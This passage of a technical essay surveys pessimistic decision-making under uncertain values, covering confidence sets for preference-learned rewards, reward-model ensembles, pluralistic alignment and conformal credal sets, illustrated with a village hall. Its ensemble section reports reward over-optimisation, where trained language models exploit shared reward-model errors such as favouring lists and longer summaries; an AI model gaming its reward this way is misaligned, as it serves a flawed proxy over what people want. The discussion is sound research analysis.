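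That would matter less if one could tell from the record how much pessimism to use. But Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each record by running the finished policies in the true environment, as is common in the field, and Cheng and colleagues chose β the same way. The resulting scores show how well a method can do once someone has found a good setting by trial. The agent in the village could tune its Saturday programme this way, but it can't try several credal set widths on the old interior and keep the best.

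### Recorded rewards and unrecorded values

Everything above also depends on a record of the rewards the agent is supposed to maximise. The hall's log is such a record if the aim is to fill seats. It doesn't record how much the evenings were worth to the villagers, some of whom may come to films out of duty.

Suppose a typical film is worth 0.60 to the villagers but scores 0.70 in the log. With b at 1.4, the penalty after 400 films is 0.07, so the agent concludes that films are worth at least 0.63. That lower bound is already too high, and it will rise with every film. Dividing by √n is right for random noise, which averages out, but the gap between attendance and value is constant. The allowance for it would have to stay at 0.10 however long the log became, and the designer would have to get that figure from another source.

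Exploration doesn't close the gap either. NEUBAY's agent can try the unfamiliar arm because it observes the arm's reward, but an agent that overhauls the hall observes only the modernized hall, not how good the change is by human values.

Relative pessimism still works without rewards in one special case, when β is zero. The critic then ignores the recorded rewards and transitions, and the agent just imitates past behaviour. The agent is still guaranteed to do no worse than that behaviour, provided the critic can represent the true values and the agent can represent the behaviour. The villagers have never altered their hall, so the agent would leave it alone. To do better, the agent needs evidence about values themselves, such as people's choices between pairs of options. Researchers have applied the same kind of pessimism to such choices.

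## Confidence sets for rewards learned from preference comparisons

People usually find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate either one with a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this. It trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's choices. Many reward functions fit a limited number of choices almost equally well, and a confidence set contains all those that fit well enough. A formula gives the width of this set, so the designer has one less number to choose. But the formula accounts only for the error from having too few comparisons.

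### Fitting rewards to choices

Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers option a to option b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing a is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of a raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. The developer chooses the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

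Suppose 75 of 100 villagers would rather repair the hall than leave it alone. The fitted reward gap between the two options is ln(75/25), or about 1.10, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.55. If 300 of 400 villagers say the same, the interval shrinks to between 0.87 and 1.32.

The model leaves the zero point of the reward scale open but fixes its unit as the gap at which people choose the better option 73% of the time. A villager who answers carelessly therefore looks the same as one who hardly cares about the hall.

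### The radius

With many options, the developer describes each one by a list of d features φ and assumes that its reward is θ·φ for some unknown weights θ. In a language model, the features usually come from the last layer but one of the network. A comparison provides information only about the difference x between the features of its two options. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all n comparisons, so that it is large in directions that the comparisons cover well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights satisfy

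(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f²,

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate and the radius is

f = C √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²].

Here C is an unspecified constant, λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and B is the maximum length the designer allows for θ. If L is the maximum length of a feature vector, then γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

When λ is negligible, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the radius, and quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles it. Raising the confidence level barely widens the set when there are many features. With 2,048 features, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens it by only 0.1%.

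The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on γ. 1/γ is about 9.5 when LB is 1 and about 405 when LB is 3, so the developer needs some 1,800 times as many comparisons to get the same radius when LB is 3. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) derives a set whose radius grows only with the square root of 1/γ, apart from constants and logarithms, which would make it about 20 times narrower when LB is 3.

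This happens because it is hard to infer the size of a large gap from people's choices. At a gap of 10, people pick the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the numbers in the village table were on this scale, villagers with H3's values would almost never choose the overhaul, whether it lost them 90 or 900. The largest loss in the set then depends mostly on B, which the designer has to assume beforehand. Questions about gambles might help, because people could hesitate over a 1% chance of losing the old interior.

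### Why the plain estimate can fail

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four options to show that a good fit doesn't guarantee a good choice. In a village version of their example, one feature is whether an option removes the hall's old panelling, with a true weight of −1, and another is whether it adds new lights, with a true weight of 0.1.

| Option | Removes panelling | Adds lights | True reward |
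|---|---|---|---|
| Remove panelling and add lights | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Remove panelling | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add lights | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the first two options, so they give no information about the panelling. The last comparison is between removing the panelling and leaving the hall alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the one villager who answers it has a 27% chance of choosing removal. If that happens, the best fit normally gives removal a positive weight, and the agent takes out the panelling, which is at least 1 worse than just adding lights. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays at or above 0.1 however many comparisons there are between the first two options.

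Their alternative, pessimistic maximum likelihood, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the confidence set. As with the ellipsoid in offline reinforcement learning, this amounts to subtracting a penalty for poorly covered features. The penalty for adding lights shrinks like 1/√n, but the one for removing the panelling doesn't, because there is still only one comparison about it. The agent therefore adds lights or leaves the hall alone, and with high probability its loss is at most a constant divided by √n. In simulations of the pessimistic and plain agents with 10 to 500 comparisons, only the pessimistic agent's loss fell towards zero.

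In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times

f · √[(φ* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ* − v)],

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy and v is a reference vector. So, as in Jin and colleagues' theorem, only the best policy needs good coverage. For problems with a given degree of coverage, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

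### The reference vector

The algorithm subtracts the reference vector v from every option's features before it calculates the penalty. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the reason with two options whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them provide information about the second feature's weight but not the first's, because both options have the same value for the first feature. Without a reference vector, the penalty on the first option can become arbitrarily large, even though the first weight doesn't affect the choice. If v is (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the penalty is at most f.

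The reference vector is therefore a baseline, with the same drawback as other baselines. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their four-option example, that would be the vector for removing the panelling, which appears in every comparison. Removal would then carry no penalty, and leaving the hall alone would carry a large one. Since a single answer can't rule out that the villagers would like the panelling gone, the pessimistic agent would remove it even if that answer favoured leaving the hall alone. The bound would still hold, but it would be almost uninformative, because the best option would be far from v in a direction with only one comparison. Pessimism worked in the example because the calculation used leaving the hall alone as the baseline, and that is nearly the best option.

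*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents a more recent method, which uses a reference vector to penalize answers whose features are unlike those of the language model's answers before this training. Those earlier answers seem a sensible baseline if they were acceptable.

### Reward-model ensembles

These formulas require fixed features. When developers train the whole network, they often use an ensemble of a few reward models as a rough confidence set instead. They do this to prevent over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true reward starts to fall.

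In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a large reward model in place of a human. The large model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five much smaller models on the labels with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues later derived these three rules from one formula.

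In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Three rules for combining scores from several reward models, the mean and two more cautious rules, were tested with up to 12,500 answers. All three improved the true reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Much of the gain therefore came from having several models rather than from caution. But with wrong labels, selecting by the mean eventually led to over-optimisation, which the two cautious rules avoided.

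In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

*Helping or Herding?* reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. Its reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, yet two models with separate pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. In a summarisation task, summaries chosen by the average score of five separately pretrained models beat the original language model's summaries in 90% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Choosing by the models' lowest score generally worked less well than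 the other rules, although the differences were small and this caution helped slightly with smaller models.

The reward models in an ensemble also shared errors. After training with an ensemble, a chatbot gave about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models favoured these changes, so even the lowest of their scores was too high.

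A later paper, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), explains why the ensemble can't detect such errors. It treats each score as the true quality plus an error. If every model wrongly gives lists an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were a point better and the models were right. No rule that uses only the scores, including taking the lowest, can distinguish the two cases.

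Adding models helps little when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of five models is as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than two. Afrin and Shihab also show that a developer who picks the answer with the highest average score out of K loses at most 2√(2v ln K) in quality, where v measures the error that survives averaging. Going from 16 answers to 12,500 raises this bound by about 84%, so the same error can do more harm in a larger search. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that an ensemble whose models share a bias leads to the policy that is best for the biased average.

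Ensembles that need less compute have the same weakness and may have it to a greater degree. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models, but its outputs share nearly all their parameters. More caution doesn't always help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can make a model exploit its reward model's errors more when training later continues online.

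### Annotators who differ in reliability

Some people choose more consistently than others, and a confidence set that treats everyone alike will have the wrong width. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function but multiply the reward gap between two responses by a reliability that depends on the annotator's background. They fitted both parts to 42,306 comparisons by about 1,500 people. In the fitted model, for example, annotators aged 55 to 64 were more reliable than the baseline group, and those unsure whether they had used a language model directly were less reliable.

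Reliability can be negative in this model. If one villager consistently prefers the old interior while the others want a modern hall, the model would classify that villager as irrational or adversarial, although the villager may just have different values.

Liu and colleagues then replaced each answer's estimated reward in best-of-n selection with the lower end of its confidence interval. They prove that the expected loss from this rule shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of preference comparisons, as long as the data cover the best answers. They tested the rule on 805 prompts with up to 128 answers each, using another reward model as the judge. Across four versions of best-of-n and five numbers of answers, the pessimistic rule scored higher in 17 of 20 cases and lower in three. For the standard version, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

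| Answers per prompt | Standard best-of-n | Pessimistic best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Both rules did best with 40 answers and lost about 17% of their score by 128. Pessimism therefore recovered only a small part of the score lost to the longer search.

The width may be part of the cause. A 95% interval for a single answer extends 1.96 standard errors below the estimate. If an agent wants 95% confidence that all 128 lower bounds hold together, each must extend about 3.5 standard errors below its estimate, and a set that contains all 2,048 weights with that probability must extend about 46. A designer could describe any of these as having 95% confidence. Alternatively, the reward model and the judge may disagree for reasons unrelated to the number of comparisons, in which case none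 of these widths is the right correction.

### A minimum for a second group

A designer can also apply the worst case to only part of the objective. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use comparisons from two groups, a target population and a protected group. Their agent maximises the target population's reward, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, while keeping the protected group's average reward to at least a chosen minimum. They fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons, and the confidence sets have the same kind of radius as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem.

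To certify a policy, the agent subtracts the uncertainty from the protected group's estimated reward and checks that the result meets the minimum. Suppose the hall's oldest users are the protected group, the minimum is 0.30, and the estimate for a renovation plan is 0.50. If the uncertainty is 0.25, the guaranteed reward is 0.25 and the plan fails. Four times as many comparisons would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.125, raising the guaranteed reward to about 0.375, and the plan would pass. With too few comparisons, even the plan that is best for the protected group may fail, in which case the agent can't certify anything.

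The certificate covers an average over prompts, so particular answers may still be very bad for the protected group. It also depends on a zero point, which comparisons don't supply. Latham and Moharrami point out that a designer can avoid needing one by requiring an improvement over the reference policy, though that is a different requirement.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

An agent can also use the confidence set to choose which question to ask next. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' *OPRIDE* (2026), the agent has a fixed record of behaviour without rewards and may ask people to compare parts of it. For every reward function in the confidence set, it finds the policy with the best pessimistic value, where the pessimism accounts for uncertainty about how the world works. Only these policies could still turn out to be best. The agent then asks about the two whose difference in value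 varies most across the reward functions in the set.

Like the questions in Regan and Boutilier's work, these don't address uncertainty that couldn't affect the choice. The practical version trains several reward and value models and compares recorded runs on which they disagree. As a further form of pessimism, it gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most. Yang and colleagues got good results on simulated robot tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

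Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study an agent that can collect new behaviour. It draws reward weights at random from a distribution based on its confidence set, finds a good policy for them, and asks about batches of runs that cover the poorly known directions. In tests, the agent was competitive with agents that received the true reward, and batching greatly reduced the number of questions.

### Errors that more comparisons don't remove

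Confidence intervals of this kind work well when people choose as the model assumes. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, nominal 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. The guarantee covers sampling error, the chance that a different batch of answers from the same people would have given a different fit.

Suppose instead that 30% of the villagers politely say they want the repair whatever they think, because the agent seems keen on it. If everyone answered frankly, only 40% would prefer the repair to leaving the hall alone, a gap of −0.41. With the polite answers included, the share who say they want the repair is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%.

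| Comparisons | Fitted gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.36 |

None of these intervals contains the true gap. With 100 answers, the agent can't tell which option is better, so a pessimistic agent that uses leaving the hall alone as its baseline still does nothing. With 1,000 answers, it is confident that the worse option is better and goes ahead with the repair.

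The reward function may also have the wrong form. If nobody included a feature for the panelling, no choice of weights can express H3. Latham and Moharrami warn that the resulting error may not disappear with more data. For rewards that aren't linear in the weights, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that stays the same size as the number of comparisons grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the exploitation of reward models as a misspecification problem, in which a reward that fits the recorded choices well may still be unsafe to optimise.

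As with film attendance, the designer would have to add a fixed allowance for such errors. For the polite villagers, that allowance would have to be at least 0.73, nearly six times the margin for sampling error with 1,000 answers. The comparisons can't supply this figure, so the agent needs other evidence, such as a secret ballot on a few of the same questions. Afrin and Shihab show that a single outside measure isn't quite enough, because its own noise can't be told apart from an error that all the reward models share. They recommend two measures with unrelated errors, so the agent might compare the ballot with what villagers are willing to pay towards the repair.

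## Building the set from disagreement between people

An agent that asks everyone in a village what they want will get conflicting answers. It could treat each villager's values as a value hypothesis and use the hull of these hypotheses as its credal set. The set's width would then come from data instead of a designer's guess. But people's answers differ for several reasons, and only some of those reasons justify a wide set.

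### Why answers differ

Suppose the agent asks each villager once whether to repair the hall or leave it alone, and 60% choose the repair. There are at least three possible explanations:

- *Noise*: the villagers all have the same values and slightly favour the repair, but any one of them would choose it only 60% of the time.
- *Missing context*: the agent asked 60% of the villagers in winter, when the hall is cold, and they all chose the repair. It asked the others in summer, and they all chose to leave the hall alone.
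- *Lasting differences in values*: 60% of the villagers always want the repair and 40% never do.

The record looks the same whether villagers disagree because of noise, lasting differences between them, or missing context. Asking everybody again would help distinguish these causes. With noise, a villager's two answers agree only 52% of the time. With lasting differences, they always agree, and with missing context, they change when the season does.

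Collecting more answers of the same kind helps only when the disagreement is noise. If the villagers share the same values, enough answers will settle what they want. If they don't, more answers only let the agent measure the split more precisely. Recording the season would explain the disagreement in the second case, but nothing would remove it in the third, because nobody has made a mistake.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, including all three of these causes. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard reward learning ranks options by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an option to another, averaged over all the other options. This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking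 by average value. The table shows a village in which 80% of people have H1's values and 20% have H3's.

| Option | Average share who prefer it | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 80% | −10 |
| Repair | 50% | 3 |
| Leave alone | 20% | 0 |

The learned reward ranks the overhaul first whether the H3 villagers lose 90 or 9,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

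### Fairness between people and caution about the truth

At most one of H1 and H3 is true if they are rival hypotheses about what the village wants, but both are true if they describe different villagers. The maximin formula is the same in either case, but its purpose differs. Taking the worst case over people is a fairness rule that favours whoever would do worst, whereas taking it over hypotheses is a precaution against being wrong about what the village wants.

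A hypothesis with a probability of 1% is almost certainly false, and evidence can rule it out. But a minority of 1% of the villagers certainly exists and will bear the loss. The other villagers can also compensate them, for instance by keeping the old panelling in one room.

Putting people and hypotheses into one set makes the two rules hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent is considering turning the hall's meeting room into a gym. Under hypothesis X, the older villagers need the meeting room. Under hypothesis Y, they would love a gym and fill it, leaving little space for the young.

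| | Older villagers (20%) | Younger villagers (80%) | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −10 | 10 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| X and Y equally likely | −2.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

An agent that is cautious about the truth but cares about the village average gets a worst case of 1.8 and builds the gym. An agent that gives X and Y equal probability but cares about the worse-off group gets −2.5 and doesn't build it. If all four numbers for groups and hypotheses go into one set, the worst case is −10, whichever rule the designer intended. The calculation is clearer if the designer first combines the villagers' values under each hypothesis and then takes the worst case over hypotheses. Latham and Moharrami's method also separates the two rules, expressing fairness through the protected group's minimum and caution through the margin for uncertainty.

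### Why asking more people widens the hull

Suppose the repair is worth 2 to the villagers on average, and their individual values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent asks 10 villagers, the expected lowest value is about 0.46. It falls to about −0.51 with 100 villagers and −1.24 with 1,000. The worst case over a hull of everyone's values therefore falls as the agent asks more people, even though its estimate of the average improves.

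| Villagers asked | Expected lowest value | Chance that nobody is below zero | Lower end of a 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 79% | 1.38 |
| 100 | −0.51 | 10% | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | −1.24 | Almost 0% | 1.94 |

A maximin agent that measures value relative to leaving the hall alone will probably go ahead after asking 10 villagers and refuse after asking 100. If the aim is fairness to every villager, refusing is right, and the result from the smaller sample was too optimistic because it missed people who would lose. But if the aim is a cautious estimate of the average, the hull should narrow as more villagers are asked, and it widens instead.

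Noise in the answers makes this worse. If the repair is worth 2 to everybody and the standard deviation of 1 comes entirely from careless answers, the numbers in the table stay the same. An agent that asks too many villagers then refuses a repair that everyone wants.

A hull also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may have an incentive to misreport their preferences under a Borda count. The incentive is stronger with a hull, because a villager can veto any building work by claiming that it would be worth minus a million to them.

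### Quantiles

One remedy is to judge an option by a low quantile of the values people assign to it, instead of the lowest value. In the example, the 5th percentile is about 0.36 however many villagers the agent asks, and asking more of them only makes the estimate more accurate.

A quantile is still a worst case, but over a smaller set. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) prove that value at risk equals the best worst case an agent can get from any set with the required coverage. The 5th percentile is the worst case among the villagers who remain after the agent removes the 5% who would lose most from an option, so the people removed can differ between options. Conditional value at risk includes those people by averaging over the worst-off 5%. For the repair, that average is about −0.06, so an agent using this measure would narrowly reject it.

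Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, also uses a low quantile. A standard reward model gives each option one score, whereas theirs gives it a distribution of scores, to show how much the score depends on hidden context. In one version, option a has a mean μₐ and a standard deviation σₐ, and people choose a over b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

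where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training picks the means and deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. Unlike the width of a confidence set that allows only for sampling error, the deviations needn't shrink to zero as data accumulates.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the comparisons weren't labeled with the criterion used. The model could explain 53% of the variation, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, so the method did detect that information was missing.

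They also used jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that spread probability over a fixed list of scores did so for 32.1% when they used its mean, but for only 13.4% when they used its 1st percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% either way, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

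The quantile worked well here partly because half the data concerned harm. A 1st percentile could miss the objections of a group smaller than 1% of the population. The spread also doesn't show why people disagree, so an option that people judge carelessly gets the same penalty as one that a minority hates.

### Grouping people

Another approach is to sort people into groups and take the worst case over them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with comparisons labelled by user, and the designer chooses the number of groups. Each group has its own reward model. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose model makes that user's choices most probable, retrains each model on its own users' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model. Before every update, it finds the group with the lowest average reward, and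 it updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Their main theorem explains why a single reward model isn't enough. Such a model learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, so each group incurs a loss, and the lower bound on that loss rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences differ more from the others'. The theorem doesn't show that the algorithm will find the right groups.

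In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, the language model GPT-4 played 60 users, split evenly between two groups with different tastes. The algorithm sorted all the users correctly by its fourth round. GPT-4 also judged the results on 50 prompts. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, judged by the tastes of the worse-off group in each of three pairs of groups.

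| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The MaxMin method was trained on equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model that was also trained on equal groups. MaxMin's gains over that model are 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points, but with 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The results for unequal groups suggest that a single reward model gives too little weight to minorities, but the larger test doesn't show that the algorithm can find a minority of one in eleven.

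The number of groups determines the width of the set. With one group, the method reduces to standard training, and with one group per person, it takes the worst case over the hull of everyone's values. Suppose a group contains 97 villagers with H2's values and three with H3's. The overhaul is worth 3.1 to the group on average, so the group appears to support it. If the three had their own group, the worst case would be −90. Grouping therefore removes views held by too few people to form a group.

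The reward models' arbitrary zero points also affect which group looks worst off. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Matching the shares of opinion

Many datasets record what share of people preferred each answer but not who those people were. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small collection of weighted reward functions that reproduces these shares. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the functions that prefer A should have 70% of the total weight. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the share of people and the share of weight.

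They prove that a collection with an error of at most ε needs only a constant multiple of 1/ε functions, so unlike a hull, it doesn't have to grow with the number of people sampled. Finding a perfect collection is NP-hard, so they build an approximation step by step. They train each new reward model on the difference between the observed shares and the shares the collection already predicts, then recalculate all the weights. On four datasets, three of them with human annotators, collections of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

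A small collection can still contain extreme views, so Halpern and colleagues also study how to trim it. They measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen person and compare this with the lowest rate any function could achieve. In an almost perfectly calibrated collection, functions that disagree at more than three times this lowest rate hold at most half the weight, and those that disagree at more than five times that rate hold at most a quarter. An algorithm can remove these outliers with a limited increase in calibration error.

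This guarantee is weak when opinion is very divided. On one of their datasets, 63% of annotators agreed with the majority on average, so every reward function disagrees with people at least 37% of the time. Three times 37% is more than 100%, so no function can be an outlier by that standard.

Trimming by disagreement also removes different people than trimming by quantile does. A villager with H3's values who agrees with everyone about films and lighting would stay in the set, despite losing 90 from the overhaul. Someone with unusual tastes in films might be removed, even though very little is at stake.

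Shares for pairs of options don't fully determine the worst case either. Suppose villagers split evenly on every pair among the overhaul, the repair and leaving the hall alone. Half of them may rank the overhaul first and leaving the hall alone last, while the other half have the reverse order, so nobody ranks the repair last. But if the villagers are evenly divided among all six possible orders, a third of them rank it last. The shares for each pair are the same in both cases, so a perfectly calibrated collection could represent either village. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mix of preferences can't be recovered from such data. They suggest using their collection to show people a range of answers, to match a user's stated preference, or to pick a function at random according to the weights, rather than taking a worst case over it.

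### Calibrating the width on past disagreement

Conformal prediction, the technique that *UNIQ* uses to set error margins, can also produce credal sets. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, built such a method for class labels, not for values. In their main test, people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs are examples with the share of people who chose each label, and the algorithm has four steps:

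1. Train a model on some of the examples to predict the shares.
2. For each of the remaining examples, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual shares.
3. Choose a distance large enough for the desired coverage. For 80% coverage with 500 examples, this is the 401st smallest.
4. For a new example, include every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

If the new example comes from the same source as the old ones, the set has at least an 80% chance of containing the actual shares. Javanmardi and colleagues checked this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Across ten random splits of the data, average coverage met or exceeded the target.

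This set separates disagreement among people from ignorance about how they are split. If the model predicts a 60–40 split and its past predictions were nearly always within two percentage points of the real split, the set is very narrow even though people disagree a lot. In simulations with 1, 5, 10 and 100 answers per example, the required distance shrank as the number of answers rose, whereas a hull of individual opinions would have grown.

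However, the guarantee covers the shares among the people who answered, not those in the whole population. Javanmardi and colleagues expect the sets to cover the population's shares too, because noisy answers make the sets wider, but a guarantee requires a known limit on the noise. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) likewise guarantees coverage only for the combined opinion of experts, and argues that this is the best anyone can hope for when the true distribution is never observed. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that standard conformal prediction may miss its stated coverage when people's labels vary. A follow-up for labels, *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024), uses credal sets to produce shorter lists of plausible labels, but with a weaker guarantee.

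In the village, a similar method could predict how people will vote on the repair, but not what the repair is worth to them. To calibrate a set of value hypotheses this way, the agent would need past cases in which somebody knew people's true values.

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) avoids that requirement by using people's decisions. Its method is built for costs, such as those drivers assign to roads. Each driver takes the route that seems to have the lowest total cost, but perceives the true costs with some error. The algorithm first fits one list of costs to some of the decisions. For each remaining decision, it finds the closest list that would make the decision optimal, and records the angle between the two lists. It then chooses an angle large enough to cover the desired share of decisions, and recommends the route with the lowest worst-case cost across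 all lists within that angle of the first. Using angles also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying all the costs by ten doesn't change the angle.

At 80% coverage, the set has at least an 80% chance of containing costs that explain the next driver's decision. This doesn't mean it contains the true costs with that probability. Further theorems limit the extra cost of the recommended route, measured both by the true costs and by the costs the driver perceives, but they assume 100% coverage.

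In simulations with 1,000 decision-makers, this method led to 20% to 30% less extra true cost than using only the best estimate when choosing routes, and 40% to 57% less when choosing items within a budget. The benefit rose quickly up to a coverage of about 50%, then levelled off or fell slightly. With only 160 decisions there was no benefit, because the data had to be used for both fitting and calibration. A later paper, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), uses conformal calibration as a common scale for two kinds of cautious decision. One kind fixes the coverage, and the other fixes a target and measures how easily a plan could miss it.

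Lin and colleagues treat disagreement as error about one true list of costs, which is reasonable for travel times. But if some drivers dislike motorways, there may be no single true list, and a set with 80% coverage may leave out those drivers' preferences altogether.

### When there is one truth to find

Philosophers have asked a similar question about how equally competent peers should respond when their beliefs differ. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, draws on an article with Gregory Wheeler that recommends a set of probabilities instead of an average. One of their arguments is that averaging can destroy a judgement the peers share. For example, one surveyor thinks the hall's roof has a 20% chance of leaking this winter and its boiler a 20% chance of failing, while another puts both chances at 80%. They agree that the two events are independent, so the first puts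 the chance of both happening at 4% and the second puts it at 64%.

Averaging the two surveyors' distributions gives a leak and a broken boiler a probability of 50% each, and 34% for both together. Under this average, a broken boiler raises the probability of a leak to 68%, although both surveyors consider the two events independent. A set containing only the two original distributions preserves this agreement. Its convex hull also contains the average, but including the average doesn't change any worst-case expected value.

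One objection is that a set of opinions ignores how many people hold each one. If 99 surveyors put the probability of a leak at 20% and one puts it at 80%, the range is the same as if one surveyor held each view. A set can also fail to combine separate evidence. Suppose two surveyors start at even odds, inspect different parts of the roof, and each arrive at 80%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the set contains only 80%. Elkin also concedes that imprecise probabilities have shortcomings in inductive reasoning.

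The case for sets also assumes that the peers disagree about a fact. The surveyors can't both be right about the roof, but one villager can treasure the old interior and another dislike it without either being mistaken. So the argument supports caution about what is true, but an agent can't use it to decide how to treat people with different values.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a single truth. In each of K rounds, an agent acts and M sources, such as annotators or reward models, compare the result with that of a reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's result may differ from an ideal judge's, but these differences add up to at most ω over all the rounds. Regret measures how much less often the ideal judge would prefer the agent's results than those of the best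 policy.

If the agent already knows how its actions affect the world, its regret over K rounds with M sources is at most about √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can guarantee regret of less than about the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 rounds, the first term is 100 for one source and 20 for 25 sources. If ω is also 20, an average difference of 0.2 percentage points per round, using more than 25 sources lowers the bound only a little. An agent that pools all the answers as if they were unbiased can have regret of about ω√K, or 2,000 here. The algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to rounds in which its estimates are very uncertain.

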